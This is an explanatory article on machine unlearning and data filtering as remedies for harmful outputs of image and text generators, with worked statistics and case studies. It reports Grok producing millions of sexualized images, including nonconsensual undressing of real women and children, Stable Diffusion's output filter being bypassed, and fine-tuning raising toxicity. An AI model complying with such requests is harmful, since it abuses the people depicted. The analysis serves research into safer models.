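# Machine unlearning as a remedy for offensive and harmful outputs of generative models

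## How generative models work and what it means for one to forget

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new images, sound or text resembling them. Machine unlearning means changing such a network after training so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first developed unlearning to honour people's requests to delete their personal data. They now also apply it to models that produce sexual, violent, hateful or dangerous material that their makers did not want. Whether unlearning can also serve this second purpose depends on what the models learn and how they turn it into outputs.

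### Learning a distribution and sampling from it

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Most such lists look like static, and a tiny fraction look like a horse. Lu points out in *Generative Models* (2026) that pictures of a horse range from more to less plausible, with no single best one. This range is naturally described by a probability distribution, a rule that scores every possible list of numbers by how likely it is to turn up. Nobody can write down the true rule for horse pictures, but a developer has a finite set of examples that follow it. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine what it does) until the model's own distribution is close to the one behind the examples.

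A standard way to get close is maximum likelihood. Write p(x) for the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to an example x. Training looks for the weights that make

(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

as large as possible over the n training examples. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so a model that treats even one training example as impossible pays an unlimited penalty. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the mathematics of these systems, states the general consequence: this kind of training forces a model to assign probability wherever the data lie. If pornographic photographs or racist posts make up some part of the examples, a model that has learned its task well gives them some probability too. The formula has no term for whether anybody wants them.

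After training, a generative model produces outputs by sampling, which means drawing a new item from the distribution it learned. Probable items appear often and improbable ones rarely. A prompt changes the distribution the model samples from, from p(x) to p(x | y), the probability of an output x given the condition y. If y is a request for a brown horse on a snowy hillside, pictures that fit become likely and pictures of kitchens become very unlikely. The model does not retrieve a stored picture. How often a model produces harmful outputs therefore always depends on the prompts as well as the model. A model that rarely makes a violent picture for ordinary users may make one almost every time for someone who words the request to get it.

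### Three families of model

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced GANs, in which two networks learn by competing. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the picture is real. Training adjusts D to maximize the average of log D(x) over real pictures x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones, and adjusts G to minimize the same sum. Against an ideal discriminator, the generator does best when it matches the data distribution exactly. A GAN never computes the probability of a particular picture, so the only way to learn how often it produces something is to generate many pictures and count. GAN training is notoriously unstable, and GANs are now used mostly as auxiliary parts of other generators, especially diffusion models, but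 some of the early work on making a generator stop producing something used them.

Diffusion models learn to take noise away. The training procedure takes a picture x, draws random noise ε and mixes them into z = αx + σε, with α² + σ² = 1, so that the mixture can be anything from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. The network receives z and predicts ε, and the training error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this over many steps. A prompt c enters as a further input, which makes the prediction ε(z, c). Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple way to strengthen its effect. They blanked out the condition at random during training, so that the same network also learned ε(z), the prediction with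 no prompt at all. During generation they replaced the ordinary prediction with

guided noise = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

which is the same as ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]. The bracket isolates what the prompt adds, and the guidance strength w sets how far to exaggerate it. Suppose that for one pixel value the network predicts 0.6 with the prompt and 0.4 without. At w = 0 the program uses 0.6, and at w = 2 it uses 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0. Stronger guidance gives better individual pictures and less variety among them. Ho and Salimans worked with class labels, such as a breed of dog; in a text-to-image system the user's words take the place of the label.

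Language models build text one token at a time. Tokens are common words and fragments of words, from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The simplest rule, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, always picks the most likely token; other rules draw at random. The probability of a whole passage is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, and training raises that product for text that comes largely from the internet. A prompt is the start of the sequence. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe this token-by-token design as the dominant one today, though they expect rivals, including diffusion models for text. The network's last step, a function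 named softmax, converts scores into probabilities that can be tiny but never exactly zero. This matters for forgetting because every sentence, however vile, keeps some probability unless the program excludes unlikely tokens when it picks.

### From deletion requests to harmful outputs

The wish to make a model forget began with privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, often called the right to be forgotten. A company can comply by deleting an entry from a database or search index, as Google did when it removed links on request. A trained model has no such entry, because each person's data slightly changes a great many weights that everyone else's data also changes. Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that the right to be forgotten was not written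 with machine learning in mind. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that destroying a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme reading of Article 17, and that how the article applies to trained models remains an open question.

The clean solution is exact retraining, which means removing the person's data from the training collection and training a new model from scratch on the rest. The removed data are called the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. Because the new model is not trained on the forget set, that data cannot have shaped its weights, so much of the literature treats retraining as the "gold standard" of unlearning. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and it requires finding everything that belongs in the forget set. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter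 in a trillion tokens of text.

Some schemes reduce the computation needed for unlearning by preparing for deletions before training. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into N separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. A deletion request that affects a single part then requires retraining only that part's model, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation of a full retraining. This counts as exact unlearning because it gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch. But much of a large model's ability comes from training one big network on all the data together, and a developer cannot apply SISA to a model already trained that way.

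Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters its weights, aiming for what retraining would have produced. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, give the classical goal in formal terms. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so repeated runs on the same data yield a spread of possible models. Unlearning succeeds if

distance(models after unlearning, models retrained on the retain set) ≤ tolerance

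where the distance compares the two spreads. A tolerance of zero brings back exact unlearning. Some approximate methods come with a proof that they meet a stated tolerance under certain assumptions. Most methods for large models come with no proof and rest on tests, and Liu names this group empirical unlearning.

A public contest in 2023 gives some idea of how far approximate unlearning falls short of retraining. Entrants received a small network that the organisers had trained on photographs of faces, and had to produce from it 512 unlearned models that matched 512 retrained ones. Retraining scored about 0.19 on the organisers' measure, the winning entry about 0.12, and the simplest method, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, about 0.06. The organisers could make this comparison only because the network was small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Nobody can do that with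 a large generative model, so a developer who unlearns something from one usually has no retrained model to compare it with.

By 2024, developers wanted unlearning for more than privacy. They had trained large models on text and images from across the internet, including toxic and dangerous material, and wanted to remove some of it. Liu separates two motives. In access revocation, people withdraw data that belongs to them and may have a right to proof that it is gone. In model correction, which covers harmful outputs, the developer wants to fix something the model learned. Liu thinks the guarantees for correction can be looser, because people already deploy models they judge safe enough without any proof.

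A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has the same two possible answers before and after unlearning, but a generative model has an open-ended range of outputs, and people came to expect unlearning to control that range. Bogen and colleagues argue that the word now covers two different goals. Removal means making the weights what they would have been if the developer had never used certain training data. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, regardless of what the weights still contain. Someone who withdraws consent for the use of their photographs wants removal and may not care what the model generates afterwards. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving instructions for nerve gas is asking for suppression. Illegal images in the training data, such as those of child sexual abuse, may call for both.

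With suppression, the forget set becomes the examples or prompts that define what the model should no longer produce, and the retain set becomes those on which it should behave as before. Neither has to come from the training data. Feng and colleagues therefore judge unlearning in generative models by how often the unwanted content appears across the many ways of requesting it, and by how much the model's other behaviour has shifted, rather than by likeness to a retrained model. They argue that two models can have similar weights and still both produce the unwanted content, and that an unwanted idea can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact passages are gone.

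### Deleting the data without stopping the output

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, showed that retraining a model without the examples from which it learned to produce something does not necessarily stop it from producing that thing. They first formally defined the output goal, which they called data redaction. The edited model should give zero probability to a set of unwanted outputs specified by the developer and otherwise follow the data distribution in the same proportions as before. This definition applies whether or not the unwanted outputs were in the training data. They then compared redaction with deletion using a bell curve, one of the simplest generative models.

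Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and any value above 1.5 or below −1.5 is unwanted. Each tail holds 6.68% of the distribution, so 13.4% of the data are unwanted. (Kong and Chaudhuri's example used 80 points; the percentages here are for a very large sample.) The model can only produce a normal curve and learns by maximum likelihood, so it fits the normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the data.

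Now delete every unwanted value and fit again. The remaining data run from −1.5 to 1.5. Their mean is still 0, because the cut took equal amounts from both sides. Their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is smaller than before. For a standard normal distribution cut off at −a and a, it equals

1 − 2a · h / s

where h is the height of the original curve at a and s is the share of the data between the two cuts. For a = 1.5, h is 0.1295 and s is 0.8664. The variance is therefore 1 − 0.3886/0.8664 = 0.5515, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.74.

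The refitted curve is narrower than the old one, but it is still a bell curve, so its tails never end. The limit of 1.5 now lies about 2.02 standard deviations from the centre (1.5 divided by 0.743), and 4.3% of any normal distribution lies further out than that. So after deleting every unwanted example and retraining from scratch, the developer still gets an unwanted value about once in 23 samples. Redaction requires that rate to be 0%. The redacted distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as the refitted curve, but it has a sharp edge at ±1.5, which a bell curve cannot have.

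Deleting more data would help. If the developer cuts at ±1 instead, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.54, and about 0.5% of new samples are unwanted. But that cut discards nearly a third of the data, more than half of which was acceptable. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) and *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) have since examined which samples to delete and how many. Both assume that the unwanted and wanted data come from two different normal distributions, and compare deleting unwanted samples at random with choosing them selectively.

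Deletion can also fall short in a neural network, although a network is far more flexible than a bell curve and, with enough capacity, might learn a distribution with a sharp edge that makes deletion sufficient. Kong and Chaudhuri tested deletion on a small GAN that generates pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Taking one class at a time, they deleted training pictures that a similarity measure tied to that class, retrained for 200 passes through the data, and used a classifier to measure the share of generated pictures that still belonged to it. The share ranged from 0.14% to 10.1%, depending on the class. Each class makes up a tenth of the original collection, so in the worst case deletion had almost no effect. For aeroplanes the share was 6.2%, against roughly 1% when Kong and Chaudhuri edited the trained network directly to avoid them. The classifier may have mislabelled some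 of these pictures, and the network is tiny by present standards, but the share left in most classes is much too large to dismiss the bell curve example as a curiosity.

Larger models can reproduce deleted material by generalising from what remains. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted telephone number, which a model may still produce because it has learned the format from thousands of others. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" yields a recognisable one because the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Perhaps those photographs belonged in the forget set too, but then pictures of children in costume ears might also belong there, and a developer who wants to delete an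 idea rather than a file has no obvious place to stop.

### Unwanted outputs that were never in the data

A model can also produce something unwanted that no training example contained. Kong and Chaudhuri found that a GAN trained on handwritten digits sometimes put stray white pixels along the edge of the picture. They set the threshold for this fault so that no training image had it. Another of their GANs made ambiguous pictures that looked like several objects at once. None of its training images failed their test for ambiguity, but between 0.06% and 17% of its generated pictures did, depending on how strict the test was. Deletion cannot fix such faults, because there is nothing to delete and retraining would only repeat the original training. Redaction is therefore the right goal, but it may not be fully achieved. Editing the network directly reduced the ambiguous pictures, though under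 the strictest test their share fell only from 17.2% to 14.9%.

A model can also produce dangerous outputs by combining individually harmless training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a school chemistry curriculum, in which no single lesson is hazardous but the whole is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting all chemistry from the training data would remove far more than intended. The training data contains no ready-made forget set for such outputs, so the developer has to assemble one, either from a description of what the model should avoid or from the unwanted outputs themselves. Using the outputs requires first finding out what the model produces and how often.

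## Measuring what a model produces and finding the cause

A screenshot of an offensive output shows that a model can produce it. To stop it, a developer also has to know how often it happens and which prompts trigger it. The developer then has to find the cause, because editing the model's weights does little to fix a fault in the product built around the model.

### From a screenshot to a rate

Measurement starts with a written list of harm categories, such as sexual content or threats, defined clearly enough that two people would usually classify the same output the same way. The developer collects prompts for each category, runs each prompt many times and passes every output to a judge, which is nearly always another neural network because there are too many outputs for people to review. The result is the share of outputs that the judge marks as harmful.

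Repetition matters because the model draws its outputs at random. If a prompt yields something harmful with probability p on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in k draws is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 2% of a model's outputs are harmful, a sample of 25 will contain at least one harmful output about 40% of the time. Even if n independent outputs are all acceptable, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate would pass the same test one time in twenty. After 300 acceptable outputs, the rate could therefore still be 1%, which would mean a great many harmful outputs from a product with millions of users.

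The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches a share s of the harmful outputs and wrongly marks a share f of the acceptable ones. Then

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p), which gives p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

A judge with many false alarms can make a harmless model appear harmful, and the correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f.

The rate of harmful outputs depends heavily on whether the user was asking for the harm. When an innocent prompt produces a pornographic picture, the user did not want it, so threatening to suspend users will not help. When a user asks for such a picture, the rate depends partly on how hard they try, since they may reword the prompt after a refusal. Developers should report the two rates separately, since adding harmless prompts to the test can lower a combined average even if the model hasn't changed.

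### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set a pattern for later tests of text models. The researchers took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as a prompt for a language model to continue. They scored text with Perspective, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare online, they drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of the scale. This gave them about 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones.

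For each prompt, five models each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The other models did so for 82% to 90% of the toxic prompts and 44% to 60% of the non-toxic ones. Some harmless-looking prompts led every model to produce toxic text. These prompts tended to contain an opening quotation mark or end partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of".

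The 50% is the chance of getting at least one toxic output in 25 draws from a non-toxic prompt, not the share of all outputs that are toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the risk per draw would be 2.7%. Prompts differ, so the true average is higher, but the published figure alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective's labels against human ratings. Three of them rated samples by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of passages written by GPT-2. They warn that programs like Perspective overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority ("I'm a gay man"). A developer who builds a forget set from these labels risks teaching the model to avoid mentioning minorities as well as to avoid abuse.

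These numbers are out of date because all five models were raw text predictors without refusal training. Today's chatbots go through a good deal of this further training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests.

### The Inappropriate Image Prompts

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight diffusion model that turns text into pictures, and anyone can download, run and change its weights. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) assembled a set of prompts to test it, called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They wrote 26 keywords covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They entered each keyword into Lexica, a search engine for pictures made with Stable Diffusion, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

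Researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with version 1.4 of the model and checked them with two classifiers, one for inappropriate content in general and one for nudity, which counted only exposed genitalia. Together, the classifiers marked 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images, with sexual content at 35%.

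Sampling error hardly affects the overall figure of 39%. Even if all ten pictures from each prompt were alike, leaving only 4,703 independent draws, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. False positives matter more, since Schramowski and colleagues put the judge's false-positive rate at roughly 9%. If the judge had no false negatives, the formula above would give a true rate of (0.39 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 33%.

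A bigger reason for caution is that Lexica matches keywords against pictures, so every prompt in the set had already produced pictures close to a harmful keyword. The 39% therefore describes Stable Diffusion's behavior on such prompts and is a poor guide to ordinary use. Perspective rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a blocklist of rude words would probably miss nearly all of them. That rating is poor evidence that the rest were innocent, because a user can ask for a mutilated corpse in polite language. I2P contains some prompts that plainly imply such material and others that do not mention it.

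### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

The largest recent measurements concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter somebody's photograph, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature for editing any picture on X with one click, and on 31 December he posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Reuters counted 102 attempts at bikini edits in ten minutes on 2 January, according to the German broadcaster DW. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

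The most quoted totals come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appear to show children. The Center drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced in that period. An AI tool marked 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. Using AI and a manual check of ages, the researchers identified 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5% of the sample. They then applied both percentages to the full 4.6 million.

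For a share q in a random sample of n, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/n). For the 65%, this is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases in 20,000, which are consistent with a total between about 19,000 and 28,000. A small test can easily miss something this rare, since a sample of 100 of these images would have contained no sexualized child about 60% of the time.

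Errors by the AI tool could shift the 3 million further than chance does. The Center gives its tool an F1 score of 95%, where

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

If the tool performed that well on this sample, the true total would be about 2.7 million if all its errors were false alarms and about 3.3 million if they were all misses.

The total also depends on the Center's definition. It counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as pictures showing sexual positions or sexual fluids. The total would therefore include a picture that a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit on a beach. The Center did not analyse the prompts or the original photographs, and it states that its figures do not show how many images were made without consent. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined a sample of roughly 500 posts, and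 The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

Two other groups measured the same flood with different definitions: the newspaper team of Conger and colleagues, and AI Forensics in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share |
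|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, drawn at random | Sexualized men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | more than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The three estimates agree more closely than they seem to. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women. Those images make up 43% of the total, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues reported. Whatever the exact figure, sexualized images were a large part of what Grok was posting.

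X's first official response, on 3 January, blamed users. It threatened account suspensions and legal consequences but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes an earlier post from Grok's own account that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its maker knows. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, according to DW, it announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

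*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos of her* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk later denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. His denial and the Center's figure could both be true, because the Center's definition of a sexualized image does not require nudity.

For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's new limits with a series of prompts, some of which stated that the person in the photograph did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, according to Android Headlines. Chance alone could account for the drop, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly identical prompts. xAI sent the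 automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" to Reuters' questions, according to dev.ua.

The problem continued after the winter. In June 2026 a *Wired* investigation found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Those images may have been old, but in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). In a wider assessment of the chatbot, Common Sense Media (2026) reported frequent sexual and violent material and ranked Grok among the worst it had tested. Grok's rivals largely refused these prompts, which suggests that the failure is specific to particular products.

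### Where harmful outputs come from

The most direct cause is harmful training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public index of some 5.8 billion images from the web, contained known images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains how the researchers identified the images without looking at them. They used PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images held by child-protection organisations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The researchers identified more than 1,000 images after checking only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B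 AI training dataset* (2023). Fingerprints match only images already reported, so the true number must be higher.

The effect of those images on what the models produce is harder to determine. A thousand images in 5.8 billion is about one in six million. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the images were likely to have an influence and pointed out that some victims appear many times. Proving this would require retraining the same model without the images and comparing the two versions. The link is much less doubtful for legal but explicit material. LAION's makers had labelled potentially inappropriate pictures and left them in for research, and Schramowski and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion chose not to exclude them.

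A model can also combine things it learned separately. TheBlaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset* recounts that, before the Stanford finding, researchers believed image generators made sexual pictures of children by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. The discovery of real abuse images added a second explanation, but the first still applies. Even if a developer deletes every abuse image, the model has still learned from the pornography and the ordinary photographs. The same difficulty arises with the school chemistry lessons that together lead to a toxic molecule, except that here the developer could remove the pornography without losing too much.

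Biased associations cause harm on innocent prompts. Schramowski and colleagues searched the English part of LAION-5B for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body", and 90% of them showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. When they used the same kind of phrase to generate 100 pictures per country with Stable Diffusion, more than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. A user who typed "japanese body" might expect a medical diagram or a comparison of average builds, but would usually get pornography because that is what the English-speaking web tends to associate with the phrase. This is a good example of how to trace a cause, because the researchers changed only one word in the phrase and found the same pattern in the training data as in the outputs.

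Training after the main run can create a fault or make an existing one much worse. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the toxic part of a collection of about 150,000 web documents. The chance that at least one of 25 generated passages would be toxic rose from 48% to 77% on non-toxic prompts, and from 33% to 93% with no prompt. The added text was small compared with the 40 gigabytes GPT-2 was originally trained on. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it further in the same way.

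The remaining cause is a product decision, such as whether to filter the model's outputs. Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, a separate program that checks finished pictures and withholds some of them. Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts that they knew would trigger this filter on Lexica's image generator and got the pictures apparently without restriction. A product that shows its users pornography can have exactly the same model weights as one that does not.

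### What unlearning could have done about Grok

Product decisions account for much of the Grok case. In August 2025 an xAI employee announced that the company's image and video generator would have a "spicy mode that can do nudity", according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* notes that this mode sometimes produced nudes nobody had asked for, so Grok also failed on innocent prompts. Insiders told *The Washington Post* that xAI had cut safeguards against sexual material and ignored employees' warnings to make Grok more popular. The Independent's summary of the investigation adds an allegation that xAI had trained the chatbot to hold lewd conversations. If so, later fine-tuning played some part. But the fourteenfold surge followed a new button and a celebrity's posts, and the number of images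 dropped sharply once X made people pay, which suggests that who could ask for images, and how easily, also mattered.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes users who supplied ordinary photographs that people had posted online and asked for different clothes. The model can make such an edit whether or not a woman's photograph was in its training data, so making it unlearn her pictures would have done little to protect her.

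Unlearning nudity would not have stopped most of these images either. Nudity is a common target of concept erasure, which is unlearning aimed at an idea in a text-to-image model. But *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudes and complied with requests for revealing clothes. Even if nudity had been perfectly erased, X would have had much the same number of bikini images. To stop them by erasing a concept, xAI would have had to erase people in revealing clothing altogether, which would also have removed swimwear catalogues and most pictures of a beach. Researchers call this over-erasure, the loss of acceptable outputs that resemble the unwanted ones. Most of these pictures were abusive because the person in them had not agreed, and consent is not visible in an image.

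A narrower target might have worked. The forget set could pair photographs of clothed people with requests to undress them, while the retain set keeps swimwear in pictures made from text alone. The model would then stop undressing people in photographs but could still generate swimwear. It would also refuse a woman who wants to edit a photograph of herself this way, which seems an acceptable drawback. X's January rule drew a similar line, but Conger and colleagues found that it covered the Grok account on X and not the app or the website. Even on X, Grok switched from bikinis to leotards and one-piece bathing suits. If the app and the website use the same weights as the account on X, changing those weights would have affected all three at once. This is an advantage over a rule that a company has to install in every product, though a badly chosen forget set could leave the same gap for leotards.

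The case for unlearning is stronger for sexualized images of children, because no version is acceptable and consent is irrelevant. The difficulty is that a model can produce them by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult sexual content. xAI could weaken this ability by removing adult sexual content from the model, but it advertises that content. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material faces a more complex problem with more grey areas. To keep the adult content, an unlearning method would have to separate it from sexualized images of children inside the weights. A model that offered no sexual content would not need this precision.

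Harmful training data may also have played a part at xAI, but the public evidence is thin. An abuse survivor alleges in a lawsuit that the company trained Grok on images of her. The complaint gives little detail, Ars Technica reports, and there is no indication that xAI used LAION's data. If the allegation is true, she has a claim to removal that does not depend on what Grok generates. The suit also alleges that xAI feeds Grok's outputs back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. A company that did this could remove an ability from one model and then reintroduce it in the next by training on images the old model had generated.

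## Cleaning the training data and training again

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to remove it from the training data. This adds a little work if done before the first training run, but a developer who does it after finding a fault has to train a new model from scratch. Unlearning tries to match the result of that retraining with less computation. Either way, someone has to find the harmful items among millions or billions of others, and their mistakes affect what the model learns.

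### Hash lists and classifiers

Developers use hash lists to find material that somebody has already identified. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, like the ones PhotoDNA computes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone shrinks or recompresses the picture. 404 Media reported that the Stanford researchers who found abuse images in LAION-5B used both kinds, along with analysis of the images themselves.

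LAION then took the dataset offline and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it worked with the Stanford group, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to match the dataset against lists of link and image hashes. The matching removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media, or about one entry in 2.6 million. LAION claims only to have removed "known links to suspected CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). Because the dataset contains only links, as LAION (2023) had pointed out, the cleaning changed what future developers would download but did not affect models already trained on the old version.

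Finding unreported material takes a classifier, and the developer removes everything that it scores above a chosen threshold. Let h be the harmful share of the collection, r the recall (the share of harmful items that the filter catches) and f the share of acceptable items that it removes by mistake. Then

share removed = h · r + (1 − h) · f

harmful share of what is left = h · (1 − r) / [h · (1 − r) + (1 − h) · (1 − f)]

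Suppose 1% of 100 million pictures are pornographic, and the filter catches 95% of those but also wrongly removes 4% of the rest. It removes about 4.9 million pictures, fewer than a million of them pornographic, and leaves 50,000 pornographic ones in the training data. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those 50,000 but also remove more harmless pictures. The harmless pictures that a filter removes tend to resemble the harmful ones, so they are not a random sample.

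### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model it released in 2022 after training it on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred labelled examples per category. People checked pictures that the current classifier had flagged, to reduce false alarms. The team also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, identified the harmful pictures they often missed, and searched the full collection for similar ones. It then set the threshold to catch as much as possible, reasoning that a developer can always teach a model more later but "it's much harder to make the model forget". The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules.

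To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit pictures. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced mostly men and the filtered copy almost only men. A possible reason is that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI thought that the original pictures might show women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Those figures lower the ratio of "woman" to "man" by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain such a visible change. Perhaps filtering removed a larger share of the pictures of women at work, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small imbalance.

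OpenAI's repair was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and multiplied that picture's training error by

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the picture counts in training as if it appeared four times. Reweighting brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values, but it cannot restore a type of picture that the filter removed completely. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the data. Human judges slightly preferred the resulting model, which suggests that removing a lot of data need not harm a model if the data is redundant.

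For the next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization. It did this to get more training data and to reduce bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). An early version could still produce nudity and sexual content, so OpenAI added further controls, including an output filter.

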